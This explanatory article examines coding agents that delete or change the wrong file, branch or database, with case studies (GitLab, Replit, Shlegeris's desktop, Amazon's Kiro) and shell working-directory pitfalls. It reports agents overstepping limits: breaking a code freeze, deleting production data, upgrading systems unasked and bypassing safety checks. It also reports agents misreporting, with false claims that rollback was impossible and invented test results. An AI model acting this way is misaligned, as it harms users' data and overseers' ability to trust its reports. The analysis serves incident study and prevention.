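# Coding and infrastructure agents acting on the wrong branch, directory or database

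## What does it mean for a coding agent to act on the wrong target?

A coding agent is a language model that does software work by running commands on a computer, reading the results and running more commands until it finishes the task. Programmers use them through products like Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The commands run on real files and servers, so a mistaken one can destroy work. Sometimes the agent performs the right operation on the wrong object, such as when the user wants one thing deleted and the agent deletes another.

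*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access, describes an attempt to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (`~`). On Unix-like systems the tilde is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a milder case. A user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

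The *target* of a command is the file, directory, branch, database or other resource that the command actually changes. A user or an agent picks out a target with a *reference*, such as a path, a name, an identifier or a phrase like "my job". *Resolution* is the process of getting from the reference to one particular target. A *misresolved target* is a target the user did not mean, reached because a step of the resolution went wrong. Agents also do damage by disregarding a rule they had or by taking a step nobody requested, but those failures have other causes.

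### Model, harness and tool call

The language model only produces text, and a second program, the *harness*, carries out the actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a *tool call*, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the call and sends back the result, and the model writes the next call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop of this kind, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code in much the same way.

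A coding agent's built-in tools do a fixed set of jobs, such as reading, writing or searching files. The harness implements these tools itself, so it can check which path each call will touch and refuse the call. The shell tool accepts any command text and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that the harness's policies for built-in tools no longer apply to these commands. The harness can run the command inside a sandbox that limits which files it can reach, or compare the text with a list of patterns, but the text alone does not determine which object will change.

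### Four stages of one request

Suppose a developer keeps the code for an online shop in `/home/ana/shop`, which contains two folders, `web` and `api`, each with its own `build` folder. She tells her agent to "delete the build folder". Four things now have to match: her words, the object the agent chooses, the command it writes, and the object the system changes.

Her request could refer to either of two folders. She has spent the morning on the website and means `web/build`, but she doesn't say so. Anthropic's incident log contains a real request with the same ambiguity. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of development in the version-control system Git). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on the local machine.

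The agent then has to choose an object, usually by searching and comparing names. If it has just been reading files in `api`, it may assume that `api/build` is the intended folder. In the case of the cancelled job, the agent went wrong at this stage by relying on similar names without knowing whose job it was. An agent can also have the right name but a false belief about what that name refers to. Anthropic lists such errors as "honest mistakes", for example when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource or wrongly treats a branch as its own.

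An agent can choose the right target and still write the command incorrectly. If it means to delete `web/build`, the correct command is `rm -rf web/build`, which deletes the folder without asking for confirmation. With one stray space, `rm -rf web /build` deletes all of `web`, and then a folder called `build` at the top of the disk if there is one. The tilde case was also an error in writing the command, since quotation marks around the character would have kept the shell from expanding it. Zhong and colleagues found another report in which malformed quoting led a command to wipe an entire drive.

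Finally, the system has to find the object. The agent might write `rm -rf build`. The system resolves a relative path like `build` from the shell's *working directory*, the directory the shell is currently in. In `/home/ana/shop/web` the command removes the folder Ana meant, and in `/home/ana/shop/api` it removes the other `build` folder. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent gets the same empty result either way.

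The source of the error affects who can catch it. A user who reads `rm -rf web /build` in an approval prompt might spot the stray space. But if the agent runs `rm -rf build` in the wrong directory, the user can catch the mistake only if the prompt also shows the working directory and she remembers that there are two folders with that name.

### The settings that complete a short command

The working directory is one of several settings that determine a command's target without appearing in the command. Programmers routinely rely on these settings to avoid typing details such as a server's full address each time.

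| Setting | A short command that depends on it | What the setting determines |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | `rm -rf build` | Which folder called `build` disappears |
| Checked-out branch | `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | Which branch loses its latest commit |
| Remote | `git push origin --delete old-login` | Which server's copy loses the branch; `origin` is a nickname for an address in the repository's configuration |
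| Environment variable | `rm -rf "$OUT_DIR"` | Which folder the variable stands for at that moment |
| Database connection string | `npm run db:reset`, in a project that defines such a script | Which database the script empties |
| Active cloud account | `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name orders` | Whose table called `orders` disappears |

Some of these settings appear as fields in a tool call. In the example code of OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to a tool that lets a model run terminal commands, a call has separate fields for the command, the environment variables, the user account and the working directory. A person tends to read the command. Settings can also change during a conversation. According to Anthropic's guide, when a user switches branches, Claude Code works with the new branch's files but the conversation history stays the same, so earlier remarks about "this file" may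 refer to the old branch's version.

A database makes the point most sharply. Companies usually run at least two copies of a service: *production*, the live system that serves users, and *staging*, a separate copy for testing. Suppose an agent has to clear a test table and runs this:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'DROP TABLE orders;'`

Suppose an agent runs `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE orders"` to delete a test copy of the orders table. `psql` sends commands to a PostgreSQL database, and the environment variable `DATABASE_URL` holds the database's address. If the address is `postgresql://app@db.staging.example/shop`, the command deletes the test copy in staging. If an earlier step loaded a different configuration file and the address is `postgresql://app@db.example/shop`, the same command deletes the shop's customer orders. A filter that checks only the command text would treat both cases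 the same way, and the database returns `DROP TABLE` on success in both.

Looking at the data first may not help much either, because a good staging system is designed to resemble production. For example, the code-hosting company GitLab used to load a snapshot of its production database into staging every 24 hours so engineers could test changes on realistic data.

### Ambient authority

The permission system stops the second `DROP TABLE` only if the account lacks the right to delete production tables, and very often the account has that right because the developer needs it for other work. This is an example of *ambient authority*, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. Unix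 file permissions work this way. A program that opens a file names the file but presents no credential for it, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account. The system therefore checks whether the account may delete an object, but not whether the user meant to delete that object.

Their standard illustration is a compiler, a program that translates source code, which has permission to write to a billing file called BILL. A user asks the compiler to write its debugging output to BILL, and it overwrites the billing records. As Miller and colleagues stress, the compiler had permission to write to that file but used it for the wrong purpose. The remedy they favour is a *capability*, a reference that picks out one resource and carries the permission for it, so that a program cannot name a resource without also having permission to use it. An agent with a capability for `web/build`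 alone could not delete `api/build` by running in the wrong directory. But capabilities would not help if an unclear request had led someone to give the agent the one for `api/build`. Joining names to permissions addresses the later stages of resolution, but not ambiguity in the user's request.

Coding agents mostly run under ambient authority. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can use any command the user could run in the terminal. Zhong and colleagues describe agents on a user's own machine as running with the user's privileges. Harnesses add approval prompts, filters and sandboxes.

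### The GitLab outage of 2017

People also act on the wrong target. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted most of the company's production database while trying to repair a different server. GitLab described the sequence of events in unusual detail in its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) and in a shorter account published the day after the accident (GitLab, 2017).

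GitLab.com ran on two database servers. The primary, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, handled all the load, and the secondary, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, kept a copy in case the primary failed. Heavy load that evening, partly from spam, caused the copying to fall behind and then stop. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the database directory on `db2` and copy everything again from `db1`. He deliberately emptied the directory on the correct server. The copying program then failed to connect. After some changes to the settings on `db1`, it connected but hung without any useful message. Another engineer later explained that the program normally shows nothing while it waits for the primary to begin sending, which the runbooks did not mention.

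Earlier that night, at around 11 local time, the engineer had said he was going to sign off because it was getting late, but trouble with the copying kept him at work. Shortly before 23:30 UTC, he guessed that the directory on `db2`, though empty, was blocking the copy. He decided to remove it but ran the removal on `db1` instead. He noticed after a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained.

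In terms of the four stages, the engineer had a definite object in mind, and neither account reports that he mistyped the command. His diagnosis was mistaken, but the removal would have done no harm on `db2`. The error was in a setting, as his terminal was connected to the other machine, whose name differed by one digit. His user account had permission to delete on both machines.

The damage grew because the recovery procedures also failed. The secondary database was already empty. There were no daily backups because the backup program was the wrong version and stopped with an error each time. The mail system had been rejecting the emails that warned of this. GitLab recovered with a snapshot that the same engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for an unrelated test on staging. The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000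 comments and roughly 700 user accounts, along with other database changes made between 17:20 UTC and either 23:30 or midnight (the post-mortem gives both end times). The code repositories, which GitLab stored separately, survived.

As one of its repairs, GitLab planned to change the command-line prompt so that engineers could tell more easily which host and environment they were on. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes a similar accident two years later. Staff had created a test copy of the university's own GitLab service for restoring an old backup, but they restored the backup to the production copy instead.

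### What an agent changes

An agent issues far more commands than a person does. Zhong and colleagues write that a single session can involve up to hundreds of file operations and shell commands, and each one that relies on a working directory or a variable could resolve to the wrong target. Small error rates add up over that many commands. If one command in a thousand reached the wrong target, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 300 commands would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented for illustration, and most commands only read files and would do no harm.

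An agent also issues commands in quick succession. This speed matters more between commands than within one deletion, since the GitLab engineer reacted within a second or two and was still too late to save the data. A person who gets an odd result may stop and look at the screen, but an agent may go straight on to the next step. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. However, an agent can print its working directory or the server's name before every deletion with almost no extra work, and it does not get tired. Whether it makes this check depends on the model and the harness.

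The user may be elsewhere while the agent works. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code describes agentic coding as work during which the user can "watch, redirect, or step away", and cloud sessions continue after the user closes the laptop. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by Anthropic, the longest autonomous runs exceeded forty minutes. Experienced users in the study approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often, so approving fewer actions doesn't necessarily mean paying less attention. Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those actions may well deserve approval, but Anthropic reports that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place.

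A user who is away while the agent works discovers a mistake late, when less may be recoverable. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it with its own editing tools, and the user can restore that copy. Claude Code doesn't save copies of remote databases this way, and it generally doesn't save files that a shell command deletes, unless it had already edited them with those tools in the same conversation.

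## How can a misresolved target be told from an ignored instruction?

Suppose two agents each delete a company's production database. One mistook it for the staging copy. The other knew it was connected to production and disregarded an order to leave that database alone. The damage is the same, and the final command may be too. But the first company needs to make its databases harder to confuse, and that change wouldn't help the second company.

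The test below is original here, not an established method. It begins with four questions of fact:

1. What did the user designate?
2. What did the agent take the target to be?
3. What did the command change?
4. Which rules were in the agent's *context*, the text that the model received when it wrote the command?

An agent misresolved the target if its action would have been within the user's request had its belief about the target been true. "Belief" here means whatever the agent's commands and messages treat as true. If the action would have been outside the request even then, the agent ignored an instruction when a rule in its context covered the action, and took an unrequested action when no rule did.

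In the earlier example, Ana wants `web/build` deleted. If the agent runs `rm -rf build` in `api` while treating `web` as its working directory, it has misresolved the target, because the deletion would have been fine in `web`. The stray space in `rm -rf web /build` is the same kind of error, because the agent took the command to mean `web/build`. If Ana had said "ask me before you delete anything" and the agent deleted `web/build` without asking, it had the right folder but ignored an instruction. If it deleted `web/build` and then uninstalled some programs to free up space, it took a second step that Ana didn't request.

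An agent can also do several of these at once. It might delete `api/build` by mistake, and without asking, after Ana told it to ask first. The answer to the supposition is then "no", because even the right folder required her approval. But comparing the first and third answers shows that the agent also deleted the wrong folder. A "no" therefore shows that there was another fault, but doesn't rule out a misresolved target.

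The test's supposition must cover only the agent's beliefs about which object is which. An agent that upgrades a computer uninvited may "believe" that the owner would be pleased, and if that belief counted, the test would excuse almost any action. The test is also awkward to apply when an agent performs the wrong operation on the right object. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that deleted files the user had asked them to archive or rename. Under the test, these deletions count as unrequested actions because the agents acted on the right files, though an agent may have misunderstood which operation the user wanted.

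In another of the survey's examples, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The agent misresolved the target if it had lost track of which files were its own, but it ignored an instruction if it knew and deleted the rest anyway. The survey classes the case as "wrong scope", which fits either explanation.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions ("vibe coding"). After nine days, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change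 the software.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's statement that it ran `npm run db:push` without permission. A script with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and the project's settings determine which database it changes.

Lemkin had not told the agent to delete anything, but what he had forbidden is less clear than most retellings suggest. Fortune describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to production systems, but also reports the agent's admission that it had orders not to proceed without human approval. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions an instruction not to change any code without permission. It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, but The Register quotes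 his remark about them right after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

The scope of the rule matters because Replit used a single database for both development and live use. Lemkin hadn't realised this. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database," SaaStr wrote afterwards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the problem in a post that Fortune quotes: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." The agent may have had the same false belief as Lemkin. If it thought it was changing a development copy, and the freeze covered only production, it misresolved the target, because the same action on a development copy would have been permissible. If the rule was to change nothing without permission, the agent ignored it, whichever database it thought it was changing.

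The second reading has more evidence behind it. Lemkin consistently described a rule about permission. On 20 July, after he had recovered the data, the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce. The accounts of that later breach don't mention any confusion between databases, so a wrong target doesn't seem to have caused it. It remains unknown whether the agent also misidentified the database on the day of the deletion.

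### Shlegeris's desktop, 2024

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a simple agent that let Claude run shell commands and see their output. He wanted to connect to his desktop computer but didn't know its address on his network, so he asked the agent whether it could log in, with the username `buck`, to the machine that accepted connections over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. Then he walked away and forgot about it.

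Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* reproduces Shlegeris's account of what he found ten minutes later. The agent had completed the task by finding the desktop and logging in. It then inspected the system and began upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It investigated why the upgrade was slow, and when the new kernel did not appear afterwards, it edited the configuration of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris "was amused enough to just let it continue", and the computer would no longer boot.

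In this case, the agent had the right target throughout. Shlegeris specified his desktop, and the agent correctly identified and changed that machine. But he had not asked for the upgrade. His post mentions no rule against upgrades, so this was an unrequested action rather than an ignored instruction. Only the last part is less clear, because by then he had seen the upgrade and decided to let the agent continue.

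The exact wording of a request can easily get lost in retelling. Neowin's summary lists software updates among the agent's assigned duties, but the post it quotes does not. By Neowin's account, the upgrade would have been part of the agent's job, and the agent would have done that job badly.

### Kiro, December 2025

The Amazon case is harder to classify because the two sides disagree about the cause and neither has published the relevant details. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, they said the outage happened in mid-December 2025, after engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro reportedly decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set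 of resources on which a piece of software runs.

Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which someone works). It said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and that no customer had inquired about it. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, the company said an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and called this an access problem, "not an AI autonomy issue". A senior AWS employee gave a different account in the Financial Times, saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

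The sides also dispute whether there was a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that there was one "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The role determined what Kiro could delete, but it doesn't explain why Kiro chose deletion, if it did. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment. The company points out that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but the engineer would have had to issue a similar command.

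Applying the test would require the engineers' request and some evidence of what Kiro took the environment to be. If it mistook a live environment for a disposable test copy, it misresolved the target. If it knew the environment was live and judged that a rebuild was the quickest repair, the deletion was probably unrequested. The engineers may also have allowed it to repair the fault by any means, in which case the deletion was within the scope of a poorly specified request. The public accounts don't show which happened, so the case is weak evidence that agents confuse one environment with another.

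### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic uses a different division. It lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- *Overeager behaviour*: the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.
- *Honest mistakes*: the agent misunderstands an action's "blast radius", or how much the action will affect.
- *Prompt injection*: text that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent.
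- *A misaligned model*: the agent pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

Overeager behaviour seems to match unrequested actions, and honest mistakes seem to match misresolved targets. Some entries in the company's incident log fit this well. In two of them, agents took unrequested actions without confusing one object with another: one hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens, and the other retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check.

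But Anthropic also counts an agent's deletion of remote branches after a "misinterpreted instruction" as overeager. If the user meant only local branches, the agent misresolved its target under the test, because deleting the remote branches would have been right if the user had meant those. The same list includes an attempted migration, a change to a database's structure, against a production database. The log entry doesn't show whether the agent had mistaken production for staging, so the test can't classify it.

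The disagreement comes from how strictly each approach interprets a request. Anthropic's automatic reviewer treats everything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this policy, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, even if the agent has picked sensible candidates. An agent that guesses a missing target has therefore exceeded its authority, whether or not the guess is right. The policy suits a reviewer that has to decide before the command runs, when nobody yet knows which branches the user meant. Anthropic says it defends against all four reasons in the same way, by blocking the action, so its reviewer has little need to separate them, but someone trying to prevent another accident does need to.

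Prompt injection needs a separate question because the test assumes that the agent was working from the user's request. If an attacker injects text telling an agent to delete a folder, the agent may identify the folder correctly. The test would correctly classify the deletion as unrequested, but it wouldn't identify the injected text as the cause.

### Rules lost when a session is summarised

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary may leave out a rule the user gave hours earlier. The user may still be able to scroll up and read it, but the model no longer receives it.

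Suppose Ana starts the morning by telling an agent "ask me before you delete anything". Three hours later, the harness compacts the session into a paragraph about the website's bugs that omits her rule. She then asks the agent to free some disk space, and it deletes `web/build` without asking. To Ana, this looks like disobedience, but the agent didn't ignore the rule, because it was no longer in its context. Zhong and colleagues call such instructions "evicted" and separate them from ignored ones because a better model alone can't follow a rule it doesn't have.

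Compaction can also cause a misresolved target. Suppose Ana's morning message had been "when I say the build folder, I mean the one in `web`", which was part of her designation. If the summary drops this message and the agent later deletes `api/build`, it has resolved her words wrongly because the harness discarded information the agent needed. In the previous case, the lost sentence led instead to a missing request for approval.

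The fourth question is therefore about what was in the agent's context when it issued the command, not everything the user ever said. This can be hard to establish from outside. A summary might weaken a rule to something like "the user prefers caution with deletions", so it is debatable whether the agent had an instruction to ask first. Judging by the overlap in its counts, at least ten of the reports in the survey by Zhong and colleagues involve both ignored and evicted instructions.

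Lemkin's early warnings could also have dropped out of the agent's context. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours of work with the agent, which is enough time for that to happen. He says he repeated his warnings, which makes it more likely that at least one was still in the context, but the accounts don't reproduce the text the model received before the deletion.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

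Much of what the public knows about the Replit deletion comes from the agent, which said that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, had run a command without permission and had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". But when a user asks for an explanation, the model produces one from the conversation, without reliable access to the process that produced the earlier command. It can describe a human motive that fits the events even if that motive played no part in them.

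The wording of a question can also shape the agent's answer. Lemkin's question already accused the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The Register reports that he also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. An agent that agrees with its user's description of events will produce a confession under such questioning whether or not the description is right.

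The Replit agent's other statements give more reason for doubt. In the exchange that 80 Level quotes, it first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. It identified its own command as the cause only afterwards. It then claimed it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was confidently claiming something it had no way of knowing. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

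If the agent panicked because its queries came back empty, they were empty before it ran the command that supposedly emptied the database, and the confession doesn't explain why. Perhaps an earlier command had already removed the data, or perhaps the queries were faulty or went somewhere else. The last possibility would point towards a misresolved target.

Experiments on simpler tasks support this caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used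 a hint, it mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither study tested confessions after an accident. But the models in both studies were explaining an answer while they worked towards it, which should be easier than reconstructing a decision later.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer doesn't see the agent's own messages, because an agent might write something like "this target is definitely agent-owned" and persuade it to approve a bad command. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results back in, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. The company suspects that the agent's framing influenced the decisions, but a longer transcript is also harder to read. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

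Agents do not reliably confess, either. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, 68 percent describe an agent that continued as if nothing had gone wrong. The agent apologised in 21 percent and made false claims, such as invented test results, in 11 percent. Public attention goes to the apologies, such as the written confession at the company PocketOS. In that mixed case, an agent deleted a production database and then listed the safety rules it had broken, according to lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

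An investigator can still use an agent's confession to decide what to check. The Replit agent named a specific command, so the investigator can check the logs for whether that command ran, when, and on which database. There is no comparable way to check the agent's account of its motives.

### What logs would show

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) links each possible cause of an accident to the information an investigator would need to test it. The paper recommends that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Applying this approach to the four questions gives a fairly specific list of the information needed.

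| Question | Records that would help | What the accounts of the Replit deletion give |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user designate? | The user's messages in full and in order | Lemkin's posts and later summaries of his instructions |
| What did the agent take the target to be? | The files and results it read beforehand, and any reasoning it wrote before the command | Statements it made after the deletion |
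| What did the command change? | The command with its working directory, variables and account, plus the database's own log | The name of a script and the number of records lost |
| Which rules were in its context? | The exact text sent to the model for that step, including summaries | Lemkin's account of repeated warnings |

The second row is the most difficult because no log directly records what the agent believed, though the steps before the command can come close. If an agent lists the available databases, reads that one is live and then deletes it by name, a mix-up is unlikely. If it has just loaded a configuration file labelled "staging" that actually contains the production address, a mix-up is the natural explanation. Reasoning written before the command is better evidence than a confession because the accusation can't have influenced it, but the experiment with hints shows that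 such reasoning can be incomplete.

An investigator who has the exact context can also rerun the same step many times with one detail changed. If the agent deletes a database labeled "staging" but refuses when the same database is labeled "production", its choice depended on what it took the database to be. If it deletes the database under both labels, a clearer label would not have saved the data. The reruns must use a disposable copy. They show what the model tends to do in that situation, which is not quite the same as why it acted as it did during the incident.

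### Different errors, different remedies

Giving the agent another rule after an accident does little to prevent a misresolved target. An agent that mistakes the live database for a staging copy can read "never touch production", conclude that the rule doesn't apply, and go ahead. It needs either better information about the target, such as the server's name in the result of each command, or an account that cannot reach the live database.

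When an agent ignores an instruction, it may already have the right object and the right rule. Showing it the server's name again then adds nothing, and neither does a twelfth warning after eleven have failed. Some part of the system other than the model has to enforce the rule. A rule that has dropped out of the context needs either the same enforcement or a harness that restores it after each summary. An unrequested action, such as the upgrade of Shlegeris's desktop, calls for limits on the extent of the task. The agent could have stopped once it had logged in, or used an account without permission to change the operating system.

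In response, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to development by default. This protects live data whether the agent mistakes its target or ignores an instruction, provided that the restriction holds. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning-only mode would enforce a freeze. Amazon's new peer review requirement for production access similarly limits what an agent can reach, though The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement applies to agents.

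To catch a broken rule, a reviewer needs the rule and the command, but to catch a misresolved target, it also needs to know what the name in the command refers to and how the agent arrived at it. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of earlier commands. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because command results could also contain an attacker's instructions.

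## How does a command meant for one directory run in another?

Every running program has its own working directory, and the system looks up a relative path like `build` from there. A path that begins with a slash, such as `/home/ana/shop/web/build`, is *absolute*. The system looks it up from the top of the disk, so it leads to the same folder whatever the working directory is. Two dots stand for the parent directory, so from `/home/ana/shop/web` the relative path `../api/build` leads to Ana's other `build` folder, `/home/ana/shop/api/build`.

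The command `cd` ("change directory") moves the shell to another directory. Programs that the shell starts afterwards begin there, but a program that changes its own directory does not change the shell's. A person at a terminal rarely has to think about this, because the same shell stays open and its prompt usually shows the directory. When an agent runs commands, the harness determines where each one starts.

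### Where the next command starts

A harness can start every command in the project root, the top folder of the project, so a `cd` has no effect beyond the tool call that contains it. Or it can carry the directory over, so a `cd` in one call still applies ten calls later.

Either policy works if the agent assumes the one the harness uses. Suppose an agent sends `cd web/build` in one call and `rm -rf *` in the next, which deletes everything in the working directory whose name doesn't begin with a dot. The second call empties Ana's `build` folder if the harness carries the directory over, but deletes both `web` and `api` if the harness goes back to the root. An agent can also wrongly expect the harness to go back to the root. It might enter `api` to run some tests, then run `rm -rf build` to clear an old folder in the root. It is still in `api`, so it deletes `api/build`.

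In Claude Code, a `cd` lasts for the rest of the session, and the model doesn't account for this, according to nikiforovall.blog's *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*. A user's note, Inklings Codex's *worktree cleanup cwd trap*, explains that the harness starts a new shell for each command and that each shell inherits the directory. According to one bug report in the survey by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code tracked the directory in temporary files and never deleted them, so more than 500 accumulated per day. In another report, Claude Code's own `/agents` command put new files in the current directory instead of the project root.

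Each shell call in Cursor has a field for the directory where the command should run. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, reiz_fizz reported that when a user had several top-level folders open, Cursor ignored this field and ran the command in the first folder. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. In a similar report, *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, the agent asked for a Git commit in repository B but got output from repository A, with the wrong branch and commits. The last line of the output still gave B as the current directory, because the harness had copied that line from the request.

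The same fault can occur with a single project. In *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, a user set `working_directory` to a subfolder called `backend` and ran `pwd`, which prints the working directory. The command printed the project root. The user reproduced this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests the cause was the harness and not one particular model. The commands in these examples only read information, but a delete command would have run in the same wrong folder.

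A directory can also disappear while a shell is in it. This happens when an agent finishes with a *worktree*, an additional checked-out copy of a Git repository, and deletes the folder it is working in. Inklings Codex reports that every later command in Claude Code then fails, which effectively ends the session. Keith described the equivalent problem in a June 2026 version of Cursor, where commands failed silently or hung (*Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*). This is annoying but fairly safe, since a relative path can't resolve if its starting directory is gone.

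Users of Antigravity, Google's coding product, may have a more serious version of the problem. A *Bug Report* on "directory drift" describes an agent that received a prompt for one project and ran scripts in the folders of unrelated projects. The report comes from a single user and doesn't establish whether the model or the harness chose the wrong folder.

### When the change of directory fails

Suppose Ana's agent is in `web` and wants to empty the `build` folder before it builds the site again. An earlier clean-up has already removed the folder, but the agent doesn't know this. It runs:

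`cd build; rm -rf *`

The shell can't find `build`, so it prints an error and stays in `web`. It then runs the second command anyway, because a semicolon runs the next command even if the previous one failed. The delete therefore removes the website's source code, except for hidden files, because the asterisk doesn't match names that begin with a dot.

The result may even look like a success. Every command returns an *exit status*, a number that is zero if the command succeeded. When a semicolon separates the commands on a line, the shell returns the status of the last one, and `rm` returns zero. The error message from `cd` normally appears in the text that the harness sends back, but the model reads it only after the files have been deleted.

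Two ampersands join the commands differently:

`cd build && rm -rf *`

Now the shell runs the delete only if `cd` succeeds. Since `cd` fails, `web` is unchanged, and the whole line returns a failure that the agent can investigate.

The table compares four ways of writing the command in two situations. In one, `web` has no `build` folder. In the other, both `build` folders exist, but the shell is in `api` while the agent believes it is in `web`.

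| Command | `web` has no `build` folder | The shell is in `api` |
|---|---|---|
| `cd build; rm -rf *` | Empties `web` | Empties `api/build` |
| `cd build && rm -rf *` | Deletes nothing | Empties `api/build` |
| `rm -rf build/*` | Deletes nothing | Empties `api/build` |
| `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/web/build/*` | Deletes nothing | Empties `web/build`, as intended |

The ampersands protect against a failed `cd` but not against starting in the wrong directory, because `api` also has a `build` folder and the `cd` succeeds there. Only the absolute path gives the right result in both situations.

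A successful `cd` can still leave the shell in the wrong directory. If `OUT_DIR` is unset, `cd $OUT_DIR && rm -rf *` runs a bare `cd`, which moves to the user's home directory, and then runs the delete there. The protection from `&&` also ends at the next semicolon, so in `cd build && ls; rm -rf *` the delete runs even if `cd` fails.

The `&&` operator can't connect commands in different tool calls. If the agent sends `cd build` by itself and it fails, the shell will still run a delete sent in a later call, so preventing the mistake depends on the model reading the error and acting on it. Some harnesses accept several tool calls in a single reply, in which case the model may have written the delete before it sees whether the `cd` worked.

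### Deletes in the project root

Zhong and colleagues summarise two GitHub bug reports about Claude Code in which a delete command ran in a folder above the intended one. In issue 17410, the command was meant for `Builds/Xcode`. The user's interruption of the agent made Claude Code's shell lose its working directory. The agent then ran `rm -rf *`, which took effect in the project root.

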